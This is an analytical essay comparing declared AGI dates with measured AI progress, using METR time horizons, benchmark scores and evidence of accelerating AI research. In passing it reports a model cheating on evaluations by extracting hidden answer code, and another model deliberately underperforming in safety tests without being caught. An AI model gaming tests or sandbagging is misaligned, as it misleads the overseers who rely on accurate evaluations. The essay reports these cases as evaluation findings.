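The State of AI Report, the annual review that predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it, publishes its own record. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 48% fully correct. It deserves credit for checking, though it chose the questions and graded the answers itself. The forecasts carry no probabilities, so a reader has to assume some to score them. Someone who gave each forecast a 70% chance, and counted partial hits as misses, would have a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving each one 50%.

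Metaculus publishes probabilities, but almost none of its AGI forecasts can be scored yet. In July 2023 its median date for weakly general AI was January 2026, a miss that scores 0.25 because a median implies a 50% chance. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, which scores 0.06. Both scores would change if the judges eventually recorded a date before those deadlines. Two scores are not enough to judge whether Metaculus is well calibrated on AGI, because calibration has to be measured across many separate events and both forecasts concern the same one. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

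One settled question has AGI in its title. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2025) drew 107 forecasters and resolved as "No". It concerned a company's claim, so a good score on it would show skill at predicting announcements.

Panels have a track record on questions smaller than AGI. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on the Olympiad and several benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI experts have also predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. This justifies giving experts somewhat more weight on near-term capabilities. These errors don't show that both groups' AGI dates are too late by a similar amount, because AI can master a benchmark long before it can do the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

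Readers can also learn from how unexpired forecasts change. If a panel uses its evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of its next revision. But the AI Impacts date for HLMI moved earlier three times in a row. This suggests that earlier respondents underestimated the chance of fast progress, although different people answered each time and the first move was only a year.

### From short questions to AGI

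Some people are consistently better than others at forecasting questions that settle within a year. Hindustan Times cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. An AGI date in the 2030s is thousands of days away, and nobody has measured how much of this advantage remains for predictions that far ahead.

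AGI forecasting also lacks most of the conditions that produce good experts. Drawing on earlier research, Armstrong and Sotala list these as repeated tasks, quick feedback, and problems that people can break into parts. Someone who predicts fifty elections can learn from each result, but AGI forecasters have had no results to learn from because no system exists that everyone agrees is AGI. The declarations of September 2026 were disputed and did not settle the question.

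AI forecasters can partly get around this. Their developers can give a system only the information available at some past date, ask it what happened next and adjust its methods, whereas human forecasters cannot erase what they already know. But this works only for events that have already happened, so it cannot provide the missing feedback on AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers still have to measure how AI forecasters' success declines on less familiar kinds of questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a crash.

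A more promising approach is to score the shorter-term predictions that follow from an AGI date. Evaluators can usually ask a speaker who predicts AGI by 2030 what should happen by the end of next year if that is right, such as a particular test score or a job that AI agents do unaided. Those predictions can be checked soon enough to build a track record. If they come true, they support the speaker's account of how AI is progressing, though the step from these milestones to AGI remains untested.

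It helps to decide which forecasters to trust on which questions before seeing their answers. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI would be if it had to rely on cryptographic checks of data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose own movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question lay outside what these systems were good at. He may be right, but he decided this after seeing the answers, and anyone could dismiss an AGI date they dislike in the same way.

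## Comparing declared dates with measured progress

A speaker's track record takes years to build up, but a reader can compare a declared date with measurements of AI systems as soon as she hears it. The comparison takes five steps:

1. *Choose a measure that fits the speaker's definition.* OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, so tests of office tasks bear on it more than a mathematics exam does.
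2. *Set a threshold before looking at the latest results.* Sarma and colleagues propose two that should make planners reconsider distant dates: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.
3. *Extrapolate with a range.* Use the fastest and slowest growth rates that the data support, as well as one in between.
4. *Express the gap in months.* Subtract the declared date from the extrapolated one. If the result is positive, the declaration came too early.
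5. *Vary each choice.* Repeat the calculation with another threshold, starting point or growth rate. If the gap changes sign, the measurements can't settle the matter.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure for such extrapolations is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes and training a robust image model about four hours, according to The Decoder.

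METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are measured. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls for tasks that take people longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages. They describe how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

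The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced METR's figures for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which were 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Those two points make b about 0.8. If the curve held for all lengths, Mythos would have a 14% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month, but would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, so the last figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a 17-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably complete tasks that take a person two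 working days.

### From 16 hours to a working month

*美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主* (張, 2025) reports that Megan Kinniment of METR counts a month of human work as 167 hours. An AI that can handle software projects of that length is a reasonable stand-in for Kokotajlo's automated coder. In mid-2025, METR's trend pointed to AI completing month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by early 2030. Task length has grown faster since then, which makes the projected date earlier.

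METR said that Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours from 16 would take 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on which past trend continues. In January, METR (2026) reported doubling times of 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Its later fit to the data since 2023 gives 129 days, or about 4.2 months.

The table starts in April 2026, when Anthropic released the preview. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the same doubling times can apply to both.

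| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to 167 hours | Months needed | Date reached | Months after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 89 days | 3.4 | 10 | February 2027 | 5 |
| 16 hours, 50% success | 4 months | 3.4 | 14 | Late spring 2027 | 9 |
| 16 hours, 50% success | 196.5 days | 3.4 | 22 | February 2028 | 17 |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 89 days | 5.8 | 17 | September 2027 | 12 |
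| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 129 days | 5.8 | 24 | April 2028 | 19 |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 196.5 days | 5.8 | 37 | May 2029 | 32 |

If the test for AGI were a month-long software project, the September 2026 declarations were early in every row, by 5 to 32 months. The choice of threshold matters less than one might expect, because doubling the length of the task adds only one doubling time. If the project took two working weeks (80 hours) instead of a month, the gap in the second row would fall from 14 months to 9. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about ten months at the middle rate.

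The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Mythos's horizon at 50% success is 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach month-long tasks between October 2026 and September 2027. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. When it revised its tasks that month, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model was the same.

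Cheating can change the result even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
- 71 hours if those attempts are left out
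- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

The first figure, extrapolated from June at 129 days per doubling, gives month-long tasks in November 2027, and the second gives December 2026. If the third is right, the model could already do them. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice for forecasting useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a program that finds the answer key. But it may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task without cheating.

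METR's 20 November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The dates in the table therefore apply only to work whose results a computer can check.

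### Astra's benchmark scores

GPT-6 Astra's scores are the natural evidence for testing the September declarations. The most disputed scores come from ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve essentially all of these environments. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard setup and 99.9% under another that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. In the second setup, it used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

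Someone who had set a 95% threshold beforehand without specifying the setup could argue either that Astra had reached it or that it hadn't. The standard setup is better for comparing companies or following a trend, because every model faces the same conditions. The other setup is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people also remember what they have just tried. Even the higher score is weak evidence of general ability, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

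Astra's mathematics results are just as striking but cover an even narrower range of skills. It scored 97.6% on the corrected top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score on the original version in July 2025 was about 5%. A mathematician who predicted in 2025 that AI would not solve such problems this decade was wrong, but these results don't show that AI can do an accountant's work, which requires other skills.

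Tests of computer use and office work come closer to the charter's "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's figures, as Business Standard gives them, are:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and needed about 75 minutes per task, while Astra needed about 40. This is quick progress between successive models. But the charter requires a system to *outperform* people at most valuable work, and a system that completes 59% of a set of office tasks may not do any of them better than an experienced employee. The workflow score is the strongest evidence against declaring AGI, because the charter also requires the system to be highly autonomous.

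On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, Astra was only a month or two ahead of the trend. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model 167 points, up from 150 for GPT-5 about thirteen months earlier. Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, which would have led to a score of 165 or 166 by September. That trend is faster than it used to be. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Brockman may be right that people will one day date AGI to about this model, but its score on the index does not stand out from the trend.

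### Research work in practice

AI research is a useful test of economic value because laboratories have an incentive to automate it. METR compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's uncertain estimate that people spend roughly $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed.

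METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same task. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. For these models it was at most $3,300, and above that amount a laboratory would do better to pay people. None of the six models was as strong as Astra, so the result is already somewhat dated.

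When OpenAI's agents succeeded at internal research tasks of four to eight hours, they still needed human intervention more than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets the 80% horizon on these tasks as flat. If he is right, extrapolating from METR's cleaner tasks gives dates for research that are too early, because a horizon that isn't growing will never reach a month. However, one company's internal tasks are a small sample, and people may intervene to save time even when an agent would eventually have succeeded alone.

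Anthropic's research appears to have sped up considerably despite such limits. In September, METR (2026) examined whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research there, as part of a short evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. A much deeper investigation followed. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its conclusions on 5 November, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

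METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure rose because newer models were added. The acceleration is hard to see in public scores partly because of three unreleased models.

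METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves, rating their productivity with the company's best internal model at about 12 times what it would otherwise be, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

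An earlier METR note shows that a large gain in one activity produces a smaller gain in total output when that activity is only part of the job. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated that this implied more than twice the output per researcher, assuming code of equal quality. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and output follows the standard Cobb–Douglas formula from economics with an exponent of one half each for coding and other work, then eight times the code gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times the output.

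The laboratory's overall progress speeds up even less, because experiments also need computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that engineers worked 1.6 times as fast with AI, while overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR's November figure is well above that and better supported, but readers can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic was allowed to redact the report and removed more than half of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

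The factor of two could also be too high. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks, and that understating earlier progress would make the latest figure look bigger. "Twice as fast" does not necessarily mean that the remaining wait for AGI is halved.

Anthropic had set its own threshold in advance, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said its models had not reached it. METR published a review of the company's risk report on 5 November, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

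Whether Anthropic has crossed the line depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, which is below the line. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.4, which is above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. She may be relying on unpublished evidence, but the published numbers are consistent with either answer.

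If the doubling time halved from 129 days, the extrapolated date for AI reaching 80% success on month-long tasks would move from April 2028 to about April 2027. The earlier date probably counts some of the acceleration twice, since the 129-day figure already reflects models from the faster period. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it was not confident in that assessment.

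### Grading the pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might come to automate AI research. Its superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The scenario also gives numbers for earlier dates, so readers can calculate how fast actual progress is compared with the scenario's. They divide the time the scenario allowed for reaching a given level by the time AI actually took. A result of 100% means AI is on schedule, and 50% means it is taking twice as long.

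Forum users began doing this within months. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while the scenario's steepest curve reached four hours by the end of that year. He considered this strong evidence against the curve. Another noted that the scenario projected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, or 11 of the 21 points expected.

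The time horizons show how much a grade depends on when someone calculates it. The best 80% horizon in spring 2025 was about 20 minutes, so reaching four hours by December required 3.6 doublings. GPT-5.2 reached 66 minutes that month, which is 1.7 doublings, or 48% of the expected progress. Mythos reached 3.1 hours in April 2026. At a steady rate of doubling, the scenario would have reached that level in 7.6 months. It actually took 12, so progress was 64% as fast as in the scenario. A single model raised the grade by 16 percentage points in four months, although the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

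The AI Futures Project's own grade for the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 was roughly 65%. To turn a pace into a date, a reader divides the time that the scenario allowed for an event by the pace. The superhuman coder was due 23 months after publication:

| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Date of the superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 70% | 33 | Around the end of 2027 |
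| 75% | 31 | Autumn 2027 |
| 90% | 26 | Late spring 2027 |
| 100% | 23 | March 2027 |

This assumes that the pace stays the same, which the scenario itself makes doubtful, because its later events come quickly once AI has sped up research. If that speedup comes late, everything after it slips by more than a constant pace would suggest. At the moment the opposite may be happening, since thezvi puts METR's estimate of a doubled research speed several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's forecasts seem to have been too high for benchmarks in 2025 and too low for AI's help with research in 2026. Applying 65% to everything after 2026 would miss that difference.

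### Why benchmarks mislead in both directions

Sceptics object that none of these measures comes close to capturing general ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The people METR times know little about the task beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone familiar with the project could. In follow-up research, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

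Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that people were wrong to read METR's original study as confirmation of AGI within five years, because the study provided little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless argued that the faster trend of January 2026 suggested a median wait of three years for AGI, though it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The disagreement depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to everything else. Training by trial and error works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can reward correct answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

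The opposite complaint is that benchmarks stop registering progress once models score nearly full marks. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam across academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% by answering correctly. Anyone who drew a trend from the last few scores would conclude that AI had almost stopped improving. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

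METR's results may also lag behind what customers can do with the models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the commercial coding tools which it credits with much of the practical improvement during 2025. Public charts also omit the strongest internal models. Models may also underperform on purpose, as Business Standard reports that Astra sometimes did in adversarial safety tests without being caught.

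Both complaints are right, but they apply to different abilities. Saturation, weak tools and secrecy hide progress on tasks that computers can check, so on this account dates for automated coding are more likely to be too late than too early. Clean tasks hide weaknesses in judgement and in working with other people, so dates for general ability are more likely to be too early. METR's November results support this division, because the models kept improving at checkable tasks but failed to design a single useful evaluation. Benchmarks are therefore a fair guide to when AI will write software unaided, but not to when it will run a department.

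### Declared dates, definition by definition

Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder by 2028 has the best support. At the middle rate, METR's trend reaches 80% success on month-long tasks in April 2028. Progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* would put that scenario's automated coder in March 2028. The two calculations share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Faster research at Anthropic would make 2027 more likely.

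The measurements make it implausible that OpenAI's charter definition of AGI was already met in September 2026, as declared. Astra completed fewer than half of AutomationBench's tasks, and agents in OpenAI's laboratory often needed help. Someone who uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans" can still defend the declaration, but no test described here could refute that version.

Brockman's claim for September 2026 is best supported if AGI means matching a well-educated adult. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is evidence of the versatility that Hendrycks and colleagues require. But their published scores stop at GPT-5, so nobody has shown that Astra meets all ten parts of their test, and its weak results on judgement count against the claim.

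Huang's claim that a billion-dollar company run by AI was already possible in March 2026 is about a single success, which average scores can't rule out. But the workflow results suggest that an AI running a company would need people to rescue it quite often.

*Powerful AI by the end of 2027.* METR's report makes Amodei's date more plausible than it was when he gave it in February 2026. The table's faster rates also put month-long software tasks within his period. But he means Nobel-level ability across many fields, and METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in an important field were 100 times shorter than in software but grew at the same rate, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about 28 months at 129 days per doubling. AI would then reach 80% success on month-long tasks in that field in August 2030.

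The same calculation happens to give Hassabis' date of about 2030 for every cognitive ability, which is some support for that date. But the calculation relies on the invented factor of 100 and assumes that judgement improves as fast as coding, and METR's latest results give reason to doubt that assumption.

*Nearly all non-physical work by 2050.* The Forecasting Research Institute's median looks late if current trends roughly continue. It would be right only if progress slowed sharply or some professional skills improved much more slowly than those METR measures. The panel's test covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a few professions where AI improves slowly would be enough to make the median right.

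The AI Impacts dates of 2042 and 2098 are for AI that can do every task or occupation, including physical work. None of these benchmarks involves a robot, so their results are no reason to move those dates in either direction, except to the extent that faster AI research also speeds up robotics.
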